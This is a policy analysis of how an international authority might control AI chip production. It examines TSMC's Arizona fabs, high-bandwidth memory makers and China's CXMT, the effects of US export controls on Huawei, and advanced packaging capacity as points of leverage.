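TSMC's fabs in Phoenix show how well a fab's know-how can move when its owner is willing. In May 2020, TSMC (2020) announced the first fab, which was to make 20,000 wafers a month on a 5 nm process from 2024. TSMC planned to spend about $12 billion on the project by 2029. By December 2022, TSMC (2022) had started building a second fab and put the cost of both at about $40 billion.

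| | First fab | Second fab |
|---|---|---|
| Process | 4 nm, part of the 5 nm family | 3 nm |
| First announced start of production | 2024 | 2026 |
| Actual or current start date | Late 2024 | Second half of 2027 |
| Time from announcement | About four and a half years | Nearly five years |

The project's schedule looked worse at earlier stages. In 2023 TSMC delayed production at the first fab to 2025, blaming a shortage of skilled workers, but production began slightly earlier than that. TSMC also delayed the second fab to 2028, then moved the date up because American customers wanted chips sooner, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Fab 2 in Arizona to begin mass production* (2026).

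TSMC completed the structure of its second Arizona fab in 2025, but the equipment was not due to start arriving until the last quarter of 2026, according to Chen's *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (2026). Once the tools are installed, qualifying the lines and raising output can take up to a year (TrendForce, *TSMC Reportedly Accelerates Arizona 2nd Fab*, 2025).

TSMC relied heavily on workers from Taiwan for its Arizona plant. It said it needed to send more than 1,000 skilled workers to finish the project on time. Tom's Hardware's *50% of TSMC's Arizona employees are from Taiwan, despite recent controversies* reports that about half of the plant's 2,200 staff were from Taiwan. By May 2025 the plant had 3,000 employees, and Axios' *Inside TSMC's cultural shift in Arizona* (2025) found that just over half were American. Most of the Taiwanese were on temporary assignments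 to train the Americans.

TSMC also required engineers to go to Taiwan for as much as 18 months of training, according to Fortune (2023), and some clashed there with veteran staff over the company's top-down management. Thirteen former employees later sued, alleging that the Arizona plant had an "anti-American culture".

The chips turned out well despite this. In October 2024 the head of TSMC's American division told a webinar that the first fab's yield was about 4 percentage points higher than at comparable plants in Taiwan (Fortune, 2024). TSMC had an interest in saying so, and early results may not have lasted, but the City of Phoenix's *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion Investment In Arizona* still describes yields as comparable to Taiwan's. The plant also had to satisfy paying customers. Apple says the plant is making more than 100 million chips for Apple products in 2026, according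 to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026), and Chen reports that the plant now contributes to TSMC's profits.

A company can teach a largely new workforce in another country to run an advanced fab as well as it runs its original one. TSMC needed over four years, including construction, and about a thousand experienced people to do this for a single fab. American support of up to $6.6 billion in grants and $5 billion in loans also helped.

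### What stayed in Taiwan

TSMC moved a finished process to Arizona but kept development of new ones in Taiwan. Its engineers are used to having research laboratories close to a new fab, but those laboratories are a 20-hour journey from Phoenix. TSMC therefore built the plant as a copy of one in Tainan, as Tom's Hardware's *TSMC Continues Working Through US Staff Culture Clash* explains. An exact copy lets engineers use solutions proven elsewhere. TSMC now links its largest sites through a central system with standard recipes and tool settings, so improvements at one can spread to the others.

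As a result, Arizona is several years behind Taiwan. TSMC began shipping 3 nm chips from Taiwan in 2023, and Arizona is due to make them in volume in late 2027. TSMC already makes 2 nm chips in Hsinchu and Kaohsiung, and its third Arizona fab is due to start making them by the end of the decade. Most of TSMC's advanced packaging is also still in Taiwan.

The gap should shrink if TSMC completes everything it has announced. It now plans to invest $265 billion in Arizona and build a research centre there. About 30% of its capacity for 2 nm and newer processes would then be in the state. It broke ground on the fifth fab on 4 December 2026 but has given no date for production.

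In July 2026, Taiwan's government said it would work to keep TSMC's most advanced technology at home, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's most advanced technology to remain in Taiwan* (2026). Tom's Hardware has reported that officials were considering a rule to keep overseas fabs two generations behind those in Taiwan. A 2025 amendment to Taiwanese law, described by the Taipei Times (2025), requires companies to get approval for certain investments abroad, including large ones that could harm national security or the economy. A government this cautious about TSMC building its own plants in a friendly country would be reluctant to let an international authority take over the company.

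### If the owner or its staff refused

An authority that took over existing fabs would not have to build or equip them, so the four and a half years in Arizona overstate the delay it would face. But Arizona was an unusually easy case in other ways, because TSMC chose the site and supplied the trainers, and its engineers could refer to the working fab they were copying whenever something went wrong.

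If TSMC's experienced staff left, the authority would have nobody to train their replacements, because almost everyone who knows TSMC's processes well enough to teach them works for TSMC or used to. If starting a new workforce took 1,000 experienced people for every 20,000 wafers of monthly capacity, roughly as it did at the first Arizona fab, TSMC's 3 nm and 2 nm lines would need about 13,000. The real number might be much lower, because the equipment would already be set up and one team could train workers at several plants in turn.

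An unfriendly takeover could also lead many engineers to leave and help competitors. Liang Mong-song, a senior TSMC researcher who resigned in 2009, joined Samsung and in 2017 became co-chief executive of SMIC, which developed its 7 nm process under him.

The authority would need a research department less than TSMC does. If its purpose were to limit AI chips, it could run today's processes for years without developing new ones. But its phone and PC customers would object, and any outside company that kept improving its process would eventually overtake it.

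The authority could shut a fab down with very little cooperation by cutting the power, since even a fully hostile workforce could not make chips without it. But that would also stop production of the phone, PC and server processors that take up most of the lines, and governments would be under great pressure to reopen the fab within weeks. Refusing only the AI designs would be far easier to sustain, but the authority would need the engineers to stay and keep everything else running.

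## High-bandwidth memory

HBM would be simpler to restrict than logic dies, because nearly every stack goes into an AI chip. China also provides good evidence of what happens when a country loses access to HBM. American export controls cut it off from most foreign HBM at the end of 2024, when Huawei was already making hundreds of thousands of AI chips.

### How memory makers build a stack

HBM is made from DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers and phones. A fab prints DRAM dies on a wafer, then etches narrow holes through the silicon and fills them with copper. These vertical wires, called through-silicon vias (TSVs), carry data and power between the dies in a stack. Machines grind the wafer down to a few hundredths of a millimetre, add solder bumps on both sides and cut it into separate dies. They then stack eight or twelve memory dies on a base die, which connects the stack to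 the processor.

The vertical wires take up a lot of room. *Scaling the Memory Wall* (Patel, Xie and Bennett, 2025) reports that an ordinary SK Hynix memory die holds 0.296 gigabits per mm², compared with 0.16 for the company's HBM3. HBM therefore needs nearly twice as much silicon to hold the same amount of data, even before any losses in stacking.

One bad bond can ruin a stack. If 99% of bonds succeed, 92% of eight-die stacks will work (0.99⁸) and 89% of twelve-die stacks. If only 95% succeed, the figures fall to 66% and 54%. Tall stacks do worse than this in practice, because slight tilts in the dies can add up and make the stack too uneven to use.

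### Why accelerators need so much bandwidth

Memory bandwidth is the amount of data a chip can read from memory each second. A language model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. For each token, the accelerator has to read the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. An H100 has 80 GB of HBM and reads about 3 TB a second. If the weights filled that memory, reading them once would take 27 milliseconds, so the chip could read them at most 37 times a second, however fast its arithmetic. Each read can serve many users at once, but the chip also has to read a record of each user's conversation, which grows as the conversation gets longer.

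HBM is fast because it transfers data over many connections at once. Under the industry standard, an HBM3E stack has 1,024 data connections, each carrying up to 9.6 billion bits a second, for a total of about 1.2 TB a second. The stack has to sit right beside the logic die, and designers usually have only two edges of the die free for memory because the other two hold the links to other chips. They stack the memory vertically to fit enough capacity into that space.

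Grunewald and Akula put HBM at about half the production cost of an AI chip in February 2026. Epoch AI's higher figure of 63% is a share of component costs only, up from 52% at the start of 2024.

Three firms make 97% of HBM wafers, and in the second quarter of 2026 SK Hynix had 50% of HBM revenue, Samsung 33% and Micron 18%, according to Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026). An authority that owned all three could cut off the memory supply for nearly every accelerator made outside China. If it stopped shipping finished stacks, chip output would fall about two months later, or later still if packaging plants had stocks. If it stopped only the production of new memory wafers, output would fall after about five months.

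### The American controls of December 2024

The US Commerce Department added HBM to its export controls on 2 December 2024, reasoning that advanced AI models need its capacity and bandwidth. The law firm Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) explains that the rule covered every type of HBM stack then in production. The rule also applied to many stacks made abroad, because the United States claims jurisdiction over some foreign goods made with American technology. Without that provision, it would not have covered the two South Korean firms that make most of the world's HBM.

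The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) gave exporters until 31 December to comply. Chinese companies had also expected the rule for nine months. Grunewald and Akula report that Huawei and Baidu bought 6 million stacks from Samsung before the announcement, and that Huawei and other Chinese firms bought another 7 million in the last month before the deadline. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, Patel and colleagues also put the total at 13 million stacks, but they attribute 11.4 million to Samsung and the rest to other suppliers. Epoch AI values the December shipments at about $1.4 billion, or $200 a stack.

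Huawei's 910C chip uses eight stacks, so 13 million would supply about 1.6 million chips, or 1.3 million if a fifth of the packages failed. Huawei made roughly 800,000 AI chips in 2025, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out only in 2026. Nvidia, which needs about 47 million stacks a year in the opening example, would use up 13 million in just over three months. A stockpile can therefore protect a small chipmaker for much longer than a large one. An authority planning a halt would do best to announce it on the day it took effect.

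### What Huawei made after the controls

Epoch AI expects 1.5 million AI chips from Huawei in 2026, with the combined computing power of 880,000 H100s. That is under 4% of Nvidia's 23 million, or 6% at the extremes of Epoch's uncertainty ranges. Only a small part of Huawei's output uses Chinese HBM.

| Memory used | Huawei chips in 2026 | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Lower-bandwidth memory | 750,000 | about 380,000 |
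| Foreign HBM | 510,000 | about 380,000 |
| Chinese HBM | 240,000 | about 120,000 |

The last column counts each Ascend 950 as half an H100, following Epoch's rating, and assigns the rest of the 880,000 to the older 910C. The 910C scores higher than its successor partly because Epoch rates the two at different numerical precisions. Most of the foreign HBM came from the stockpile, but some was diverted to China after the controls began.

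The number of Huawei chips with HBM therefore falls slightly, from about 800,000 in 2025 to about 750,000 in 2026. Without the controls, it would probably have grown quickly. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues forecast that Huawei could make more than 5 million 910C chips in 2026 if it had enough HBM for all the logic dies China could supply. At about 0.8 H100-equivalents each, these would have equalled about 4 million H100s, or 17% of Nvidia's output. On those figures, the memory shortage cut Huawei's output by more than three quarters.

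This estimate is probably near the upper end of the possible effect, because it assumes that China's advanced fabs would have made AI chips instead of phone processors. The same forecast put Huawei's actual output for 2026 at 300,000 chips, a fifth of Epoch's later estimate, partly because it discounted chips with slower memory.

Chinese companies and officials have behaved as if memory were the main constraint. During trade talks in 2025, Beijing asked Washington to relax the controls on HBM but did not ask for lithography machines or more access to TSMC. Reuters reports that Huawei, Cambricon and two other Chinese designers raised their AI chip prices by 20–50% in September 2026 as memory costs rose. *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026) reports that Cambricon's latest sales fell short of expectations as its chip supply tightened.

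### Scarce memory or weaker logic?

Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei used only Chinese HBM, its computing output would stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Epoch divides this gap into how much usable HBM each company has and how much computing power it gets from each gigabyte.

| Nvidia's advantage over Huawei on Chinese HBM | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Computing power per gigabyte | 2.7 times | 9 times |
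| Total computing power | about 200 times | about 100 times |

Nvidia's lead over Huawei in 2026 comes mostly from having more memory. If Huawei had as much HBM as Nvidia and could make enough logic dies to go with it, Nvidia's lead would shrink from 200 times to 2.7 times. If Huawei instead matched Nvidia's computing power per gigabyte but had no more memory than it does now, Nvidia would still be 73 times ahead. By 2028 the amount of memory and the computing power per gigabyte will matter almost equally, because China will have more HBM and Nvidia's chips will have improved faster than Huawei's.

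The second row depends on both the quality of the logic and how much memory designers put in each chip. Epoch assumes that Nvidia's main chip in 2028 will have 256 GB. If Nvidia used the full terabyte it first planned, its advantage per gigabyte would be closer to twofold than ninefold.

More memory would raise Huawei's output only until the company ran short of logic. To use 73 times as much HBM in 2026, it would have to make about 17.5 million chips instead of 240,000. SMIC could make only about 15 million at a 30% yield, even if it gave all its advanced wafers to Huawei. Epoch estimates that in 2028, even with eleven times as much HBM, Huawei would produce only about 11% as much as Nvidia.

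The gap is smaller for work that depends on reading memory quickly. Measured by total memory bandwidth, Huawei's output using Chinese HBM rises from 1.4% of Nvidia's in 2026 to 3.2% in 2028. Memory bandwidth may be the better measure for running chatbots, and total arithmetic for training.

### How much HBM China is making

Estimates of China's HBM output for 2026 differ by a factor of more than five.

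| Source | HBM stacks in 2026 | AI chips they could supply |
|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Akula | 7 million | 600,000, with eight stacks each |
| Patel and colleagues | 2 million | 250,000–300,000, with eight stacks each |
| Epoch AI | about 1.2 million (implied) | 240,000 for Huawei, with four stacks each |

Grunewald and Akula call their 7 million units "dies", but their other figures make sense only if the units are stacks. They assume eight stacks per chip and a 70% packaging yield, which gives about 610,000 chips (7 million × 0.7 ÷ 8). If the units were single memory dies, with eight in each stack, they would be enough for only about 77,000 chips.

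Epoch AI calculates its total from Huawei's assumed share. Huawei's 240,000 chips need 960,000 stacks. Epoch assumes that Huawei gets three quarters of the output of CXMT, China's largest memory maker, and all the output of XMC, a smaller firm that makes a tenth as much as CXMT. China as a whole would then make about 1.2 million stacks, or somewhat more if some packages failed.

Much of the disagreement may be about timing. Wang, Xie and Patel (2026) estimate in *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* that CXMT used 5,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025 and will use about 30,000 at the end of 2026. They put its yield on eight-die HBM3 at about 25%. At the density of SK Hynix's HBM3, a 24 GB stack needs eight dies of 150 mm² each. A wafer has room for about 417 such dies, enough for 52 stacks if all of them worked and 13 at CXMT's yield.

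At 30,000 wafers a month, CXMT would make 4.7 million of these stacks a year, or about 7 million if it made 16 GB stacks. But the chips that Huawei finishes in 2026 can only use memory from wafers that CXMT started by July. If CXMT expanded steadily, it had started about 118,000 wafers by then, enough for 1.5 million stacks. Grunewald and Akula's figure is therefore plausible for the rate CXMT may reach this December, but probably several times too high for the whole year.

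### CXMT's move from HBM3 to HBM3E

In January, Tom's Hardware reported in *Chinese semiconductor industry gears up for domestic HBM3 production* that CXMT would start mass-producing HBM3 in 2026 and had already sent samples to Huawei. By June, Wang and colleagues thought CXMT was still struggling to produce eight-die HBM3 reliably. They saw a growing chance that it would skip to HBM3E, the next generation, because customers wanted a more competitive product for 2027.

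CXMT now seems to be making HBM3E memory. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory*, published in September, describes early manufacturing runs that a company starts before it has fully proved the process. Cambricon and Alibaba's chip designer, T-Head, were testing the memory and could use it in products in 2027. In late October, Reuters reported that CXMT expected to begin limited production within two months.

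Only 20–30% of CXMT's HBM3E is usable, compared with around 70% at SK Hynix, according to people who spoke to Reuters. In tests, CXMT's HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's older HBM3. Samsung was already selling HBM4 in July, so CXMT is at least one generation behind. CXMT's HBM3E will probably cost more than foreign versions, but Chinese chip designers have few other suppliers.

### How soon China could replace foreign HBM

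Low yields matter less to a government that wants its own supply at any price. With a yield of 25% instead of 70%, CXMT needs 2.8 times as many wafers to make the same number of stacks, but it has plenty. Wang and colleagues expect its total capacity to reach about 350,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, close to Micron's 385,000. If CXMT used half of that for HBM at its present yield, it could make about 27 million stacks a year, more than half of what Nvidia needs in the opening example.

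CXMT cannot do this yet because it lacks enough equipment for making TSVs and stacking dies. It also has commercial reasons to hold back, since ordinary DRAM gives it more than three times as many bits per wafer and better profits. Wang and colleagues still expect that government pressure will raise its HBM capacity to 55,000 wafers a month by the end of 2027 and 100,000 by the end of 2028.

The controls slow this expansion but leave important gaps. Epoch AI finds that American rules restrict the tools that fill the vertical holes with metal, but not most of the machines that align and bond dies. Etching tools from Japan's Tokyo Electron are also outside the rules. Grunewald and Akula cite an analysis concluding that CXMT already has enough equipment for its HBM production through 2026 or 2027. Chinese firms are developing their own etching and bonding tools, although nobody has shown that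 these are ready for mass production.

If an authority halted HBM production outside China, how long it could keep control would depend on how many chips China could make in absolute terms. The forecast that Huawei will stay at 1% of Nvidia's output is misleading here because it assumes that Nvidia keeps growing, which it would not do under a halt. Epoch expects Huawei to make about 1 million H100-equivalents with Chinese HBM in 2028, roughly 4% of what Nvidia will make in 2026. In an optimistic scenario for 2030, with 600,000 Chinese wafers a month going to HBM, Huawei makes 12–18 million, or between half and four fifths of Nvidia's 2026 output.

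An authority that owned the three leading firms but not CXMT would therefore have strong control for perhaps two or three years, and much less by 2030. If it also owned CXMT, other countries would take far longer to catch up. CXMT started in 2016 and made its first annual profit in 2025, after accumulating a deficit of about 37 billion yuan (roughly $5 billion). The city of Hefei, which funded 80% of the first phase, kept supporting it through the losses. Even with similar backing, a country with no memory industry would probably also need close to a decade.

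### Chips that do without HBM

Epoch AI thinks the Ascend 950PR, a Huawei chip without HBM, probably uses LPDDR (the low-power DRAM found in phones) or something similar. The table shows how long several chips would take to read 80 GB of weights.

| Chip | Type of memory | Bandwidth | Time to read 80 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei 950PR | Probably LPDDR | 1.6 TB/s | 50 ms |
| Huawei 910C | HBM | about 3.2 TB/s | 25 ms |
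| Huawei 950DT | HBM | 4 TB/s | 20 ms |
| Nvidia B300 | HBM | 8 TB/s | 10 ms |

Huawei designed the 950PR for the first stage of answering a request, when a model processes the user's prompt. A chip can work on many of the prompt's tokens together, so it does more arithmetic for every byte it reads. Writing the answer token by token needs more bandwidth, and Huawei keeps its scarce HBM for chips that do that. Patel and colleagues think slower memory is unsuitable for running leading models on a large scale or for the reinforcement learning used to train them. But the design still has uses, since Nvidia sells a workstation chip with roughly the same arithmetic speed and bandwidth.

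Memory supply would not stop Huawei from making many more of these chips. Each has 128 GB of memory, so 750,000 of them need 96 million GB. At the density of ordinary SK Hynix DRAM, that takes about 4,000 wafers a month, or just over 1% of CXMT's capacity. Even if it took twice as many wafers, CXMT could easily supply the memory for several million chips. An authority that owned every HBM plant in the world would have no direct way to stop this, though it could still limit the logic dies if it also owned the fabs.

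Huawei's published plans through 2029 do not include more chips of this kind, which suggests that it would prefer HBM if it could get enough. The plans could change if the shortage continued. New algorithms could also make slower memory more useful, and a worldwide halt in HBM supply would give every AI company a reason to look for such algorithms.

Some designs keep a model in SRAM, a type of memory on the logic die that is extremely fast but takes up far more silicon per bit than DRAM. The American company Cerebras makes a processor that fills a whole wafer, and the version built on TSMC's 7 nm process has 40 GB of SRAM. If each of Nvidia's 5.9 million chips had 288 GB of HBM, like the B300, replacing it all with SRAM would take about 42 million such wafers a year. TSMC's 3 nm and 2 nm lines together can process only about 3 million wafers a year.

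A state with more modest aims would need to replace less of this memory, because much of it holds copies of the same models. A model with a terabyte of weights would fit on 25 Cerebras wafers. SMIC's 60,000 advanced wafers a month could in principle hold 2,400 copies, if China could match Cerebras's design and its ways of working around defects. This would be an expensive way to run AI, but the authority would have to control fabs to prevent it.

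### Why ordinary memory is in short supply

HBM wafers come from the same fabs as the memory in phones, PCs and servers. As AI companies bought more HBM, memory makers moved wafers away from ordinary DRAM. Grunewald and Akula cite an estimate that DRAM costs rose by 50% in the last quarter of 2025. In June 2026, Wang and colleagues described the shortage as the worst in four decades. They expected supply to fall short of demand by about 7–9% in 2026 and 11–15% in 2027, and thought the shortage might last through 2028.

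They also expect CXMT's 100,000 HBM wafers a month to be 12% of the world's HBM wafers in 2028, and its total of 500,000 wafers a month to be about 17% of all DRAM wafers. These forecasts imply that HBM would take about 830,000 of the world's 2.9 million DRAM wafers a month, or 28%. If the authority stopped HBM production and the firms moved all those wafers back to ordinary memory, the supply of ordinary memory would rise by nearly 40%.

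Phone and PC buyers would therefore gain from a limit on HBM while the shortage lasted. The memory makers might accept a modest limit too, since ordinary DRAM currently earns them more than HBM. They would be less likely to accept a complete halt, because so much extra DRAM would push prices down sharply. Howell (2026), in *Beyond the Memory Cycle*, warns that overcapacity is possible even without a halt. South Korea's government would have to consider what a glut would do to two of its largest companies.

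### Which part an authority could buy

Buying the companies outright would be extremely expensive. Wang and colleagues expect the DRAM market to approach $1 trillion in 2027, and the three leading firms had operating margins of 73–84% in early 2026. If the firms had 80% of that market and a 70% margin, they would earn about $560 billion a year. Even at five times those earnings, their DRAM businesses would cost $2.8 trillion, several times the €500 billion estimated for ASML. The authority would also become the main supplier of memory for the world's phones, PCs and servers.

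The authority could instead buy only the equipment that turns ordinary DRAM into HBM. According to Patel and colleagues, converting a DRAM line mainly means adding tools to etch and fill the vertical holes (TSVs), thin the wafers and put bumps on both sides. The present owners could keep their fabs and sell partly finished wafers to the authority, which would add the TSVs, stack the dies and sell the stacks. In China, CXMT already relies on separate packaging firms for some of this work. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron do it themselves, so a sale would split teams that now work closely together.

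The split would be hard to manage because the memory die and the stack depend on each other. Every die has to pass power to the ones above it, and each company has its own layout for this. SK Hynix, for example, put almost six times as many power connections in its HBM3E as before. If a stack failed, the authority and the fab would have to work out whose fault it was, and the fab would have to share design secrets to help solve the problem.

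Stacking, the part that the authority could buy, is probably easier to copy than making the memory dies. Wang and colleagues model CXMT's HBM3 yield as 35% for the dies and 70% for stacking. By these estimates, CXMT loses far more at the wafer stage, although the paper calls stacking the major obstacle. After the sale, the three firms would still know how to make good HBM dies, and they could buy new tools and start stacking again. The authority would therefore need a treaty that forbade them to do so and inspectors in their fabs.

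The stacking plants would depend on outside suppliers too. SK Hynix bought all its bonding machines for HBM from the South Korean firm Hanmi until autumn 2024, when it placed a large order with one of Hanmi's competitors. Hanmi responded in April 2025 by withdrawing its service engineers from SK Hynix's fabs. Patel and colleagues judged that within months, and perhaps weeks, SK Hynix would have been unable to ship its main products without them. SK Hynix placed a small order with Hanmi, and the engineers returned. Several other firms are now developing competing machines, which should make such pressure less effective.

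CXMT's history shows how memory know-how can move to a new owner. Its technology came largely from Qimonda, a German DRAM maker that went bankrupt in 2009. CXMT licensed Qimonda's patents and obtained about 2.8 TB of its technical documents. It also hired former Qimonda engineers, including Karl-Heinz Kuesters, who could advise on which designs to keep and how to move them from the laboratory into volume production. Wang and colleagues consider such people more important to CXMT's later progress than the documents. An authority would start with working factories, but it would need to keep many of the engineers who run them, and CXMT has recruited heavily in South Korea and Taiwan.

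The authority could more cheaply buy all the stacks the plants make instead of the plants themselves, much as the Trust bought Congolese ore without owning the mine. It could then decide which chip designers received HBM and how much. Four American companies already take about 90% of it, so the authority would have few customers. But the arrangement would last only while the makers and their governments honoured the contract, and CXMT would have little reason to sign one unless China's government told it to.

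## Advanced packaging plants

Logic dies and HBM stacks cannot run an AI model until a packaging plant joins them. The most advanced of these plants package nearly nothing but AI chips, and a halt there would cut shipments within about two months. But packaging doesn't require EUV machines, and Huawei already gets hundreds of thousands of AI chips packaged each year.

### How TSMC assembles a CoWoS package

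TSMC has mass-produced CoWoS packages since about 2013, according to SemiWiki's *CoWoS® (Chip-on-Wafer-on-Substrate) Wiki*. A fab first makes the interposer by adding copper-filled holes, like those in HBM dies, to a blank wafer and printing a few layers of wiring on top. These wires can be far coarser than those in a logic die. AnandTech's *3DFabric* explains that fabs often use a process of around 65 nm, many generations behind the leading edge, and that the interposer can come from a different company than the logic dies.

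Machines then place tested logic dies and HBM stacks side by side on the interposer, which is still part of a whole wafer. Thousands of solder bumps, a few hundredths of a millimetre apart, connect each die to the wiring below. The plant grinds down the back of the wafer until the copper in the holes shows, adds larger solder bumps there and cuts the wafer into modules, as WikiChip's *Chip-on-Wafer-on-Substrate (CoWoS)* describes. The plant then mounts each module on a substrate, a small layered board that spreads the connections far enough apart for an ordinary circuit board. It seals the package, adds a lid to carry away heat and tests the result.

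An interposer is usually larger than the 850 mm² that a lithography machine can expose at once, so the fab has to join several exposures precisely. TSMC also offers a version called CoWoS-L, which uses small pieces of silicon where the wiring must be densest, and cheaper wiring layers elsewhere.

### Where parts become countable chips

AI chips are easiest to count at the packaging stage. Counts of wafers or memory stacks are less reliable, because a logic wafer may hold 42 good dies or only six, and a memory stack can go into any compatible chip. Once a plant has joined two logic dies to eight memory stacks, they form one accelerator that is hard to take apart. Nvidia's expected output for 2026 is about 16,000 packages a day, few enough for a plant to number each one and record its tests.

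Inspectors could also compare inputs with outputs far more accurately than at a uranium separation plant, because they can count packages individually. The main uncertainty is which packages work.

Managers could still exploit that uncertainty. Suppose they have parts for 5.9 million chips and achieve a 98% yield, but report 90%. They could divert about 470,000 working chips, or 1.8 million H100-equivalents, which is twice Huawei's expected output for 2026. To hide this, they would need to show inspectors 590,000 failed packages but would have only 118,000. They might make up the difference with dummies, so inspectors would have to test a sample of the rejects and then destroy all the rejects.

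### How much capacity exists, and who uses it

TSMC does not publish its CoWoS capacity. The table combines benchmarks that Epoch AI uses for past years with forecasts from TrendForce's *TSMC CoWoS Supply-Demand Gap Reportedly Seen Narrowing from 20% to 10%* (2026), Chen's *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (2026) and AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026).

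| Date | TSMC's capacity, wafers a month | Source |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | 13,000–16,000 | Epoch AI |
| End of 2024 | 35,000–40,000 | Epoch AI |
| End of 2025 | 65,000–75,000 | Epoch AI |
| 2026 | 120,000–140,000 (forecast) | TrendForce |
| 2027 | At least 200,000 (forecast) | Chen |
| 2028 | 260,000 (plan) | AsiaAI.FYI |

TrendForce also expects contract packagers, which assemble and test chips for other companies, to add 50,000–60,000 wafers a month in 2026. TSMC would then have about 70% of the total.

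Four AI chip designers used about 90% of CoWoS capacity in 2025, according to Epoch AI, so phone and PC makers would lose little from a halt. The AI share may fall somewhat. *TSMC packaging shift could boost AMD CoWoS share and trim Nvidia's allocation* (Yang, 2026) reports that Morgan Stanley expects AMD to take more capacity in 2027, as AI agents create demand for server processors. But many of those processors will work beside AI accelerators.

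Packaging was still scarce this autumn. In June, TrendForce reported that supply was about 20% short of demand and that investors expected the gap to halve by the end of the year. In October, Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* linked the possible increase to strained capacity and slow equipment deliveries. However, Chiam and colleagues argue that logic wafers and memory have become the main constraints. If they are right, packaging plants may soon have spare capacity, in which case closing a few lines would not reduce chip output. The authority would do better to cap the number of packages or their total computing power.

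The number of wafers is also becoming a less reliable measure of the number of chips. A Blackwell-sized chip needs an interposer of roughly 2,800 mm², and about 16 of those fit on a wafer. According to Epoch AI, TSMC's largest packages will grow from 5.5 times the area of a single exposure in 2026 to 14 times in 2028. About ten square interposers of the 2026 size fit on a wafer, but only three of the 2028 size. TSMC is therefore developing a method that uses large rectangular panels instead of round wafers. TrendForce expects pilot production in mid-2027 and full production in 2028 or 2029, so an authority that bought today's plants would soon need to buy different ones.

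### How soon a halt would cut shipments

Packaging starts about eight weeks before a chip ships. If the authority refused to start new packages but let the plants finish those already started, Nvidia would receive about 900,000 more chips at its 2026 rate before shipments ended. If it also stopped work on unfinished packages, shipments could end within days, apart from stocks of finished chips. A halt at a fab would take at least ten weeks to have the same effect.

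Stocks of unpackaged dies would prolong chip production after a fab halt, as they did for Huawei, but after a packaging halt they would just pile up. Testing and cutting a logic wafer takes one to four weeks, so dies for 110,000–450,000 Nvidia chips are probably at that step at any time. Wafers still in the fab hold enough dies for another 1.5–2 million chips.

If fabs and memory makers kept working while packaging was halted, the stockpile of unpackaged parts would grow each week by enough for 113,000 accelerators. The owners of those parts would lose money every day, and anyone with a working packaging line could turn the parts into chips within two months. The authority would need to take custody of the parts or persuade the fabs to stop as well.

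### Who else can package AI chips

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten) states that CoWoS has no current alternative at comparable scale or yield. Probably no single competitor can match it, but TSMC's competitors together could replace much of what Nvidia uses.

The largest contract packagers are ASE in Taiwan, which owns another packager, SPIL, and Amkor in the United States. Their expected new capacity is about 660,000 wafers a year. At 16 chips per wafer, that capacity could package 10.6 million Blackwell-sized chips a year, nearly twice Nvidia's output for 2026.

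A less generous estimate uses Nvidia's bookings. Chen and Chen report in *TSMC expands CoWoS capacity with Nvidia booking over half for 2026-27* that Nvidia reserved more than half of TSMC's capacity. TrendForce puts that capacity at about 1.3 million for 2026, presumably in wafers. Nvidia would therefore use at least 650,000 wafers for 5.9 million chips, or at most about nine chips per wafer. Larger Rubin packages, other Nvidia products and chips due to ship in 2027 may explain the difference. The contract packagers could still make 5.9 million chips at nine per wafer.

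These figures assume that the contract packagers can do every step themselves. Some of their capacity may cover only mounting and testing, or rely on interposers from TSMC. Still, an authority that owned only TSMC's plants might lose control within months.

Intel uses a different method, EMIB, which embeds small silicon bridges in the substrate under the edges of neighbouring dies instead of using a large interposer. SemiMedia reports that TrendForce considers EMIB and SPIL's bridge method, FOEB, similar in capability to CoWoS. Intel planned EMIB packages with up to twelve HBM stacks for 2026 and more than 24 by 2028, according to TechPowerUp's *News Posts matching #CoWoS*. Samsung also sells packaging with silicon interposers, under the name I-Cube.

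Intel's foundry has little outside business so far. Its sales to other companies in 2025 were $307 million, mostly for advanced packaging, according to Tom's Hardware. At TSMC's reported price of about $10,000 per CoWoS wafer, that would pay for about 2,600 wafers a month. Designers would also have to adapt their packages to Intel's method, which would delay a switch to it.

### How long a new plant would take

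A state that wanted its own packaging plant could make the interposers in an old fab, as TSMC has shown by turning to GlobalFoundries, an American company that mostly makes less advanced chips. Taipei Times' *GlobalFoundries rallies after US$2bn TSMC deal* (2026) reports that GlobalFoundries will make interposers for TSMC in New York under a five-year contract. The companies announced the deal in October 2026 and expect volume production to begin in the first half of 2028, 15 to 21 months later.

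The rest of the plant could be ready in a similar time. Chen reports that packaging equipment takes at least seven to nine months to arrive. TSMC is converting a former LCD factory in Tainan, where it began installing tools in the first quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce. Tom's Hardware reports an expected capacity of more than 40,000 wafers a month there by late 2026. If a state waited eight months for tools, then took nine more to install them and raise output, it would need about a year and a half. A newcomer would probably take longer than TSMC, but it could start with a much smaller plant.

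### Huawei's plans depend on packaging

Huawei will make about 750,000 chips with HBM this year. It presumably packages them in China, because American controls would make it hard to have the work done abroad. If about 20 such chips fit on a wafer and 70% of packages work, Huawei needs roughly 4,500 wafers a month. That is about a ninth of the expected output of TSMC's converted LCD factory. China has large contract packagers, such as JCET and Tongfu Microelectronics, and many fabs that can make 65 nm wiring.

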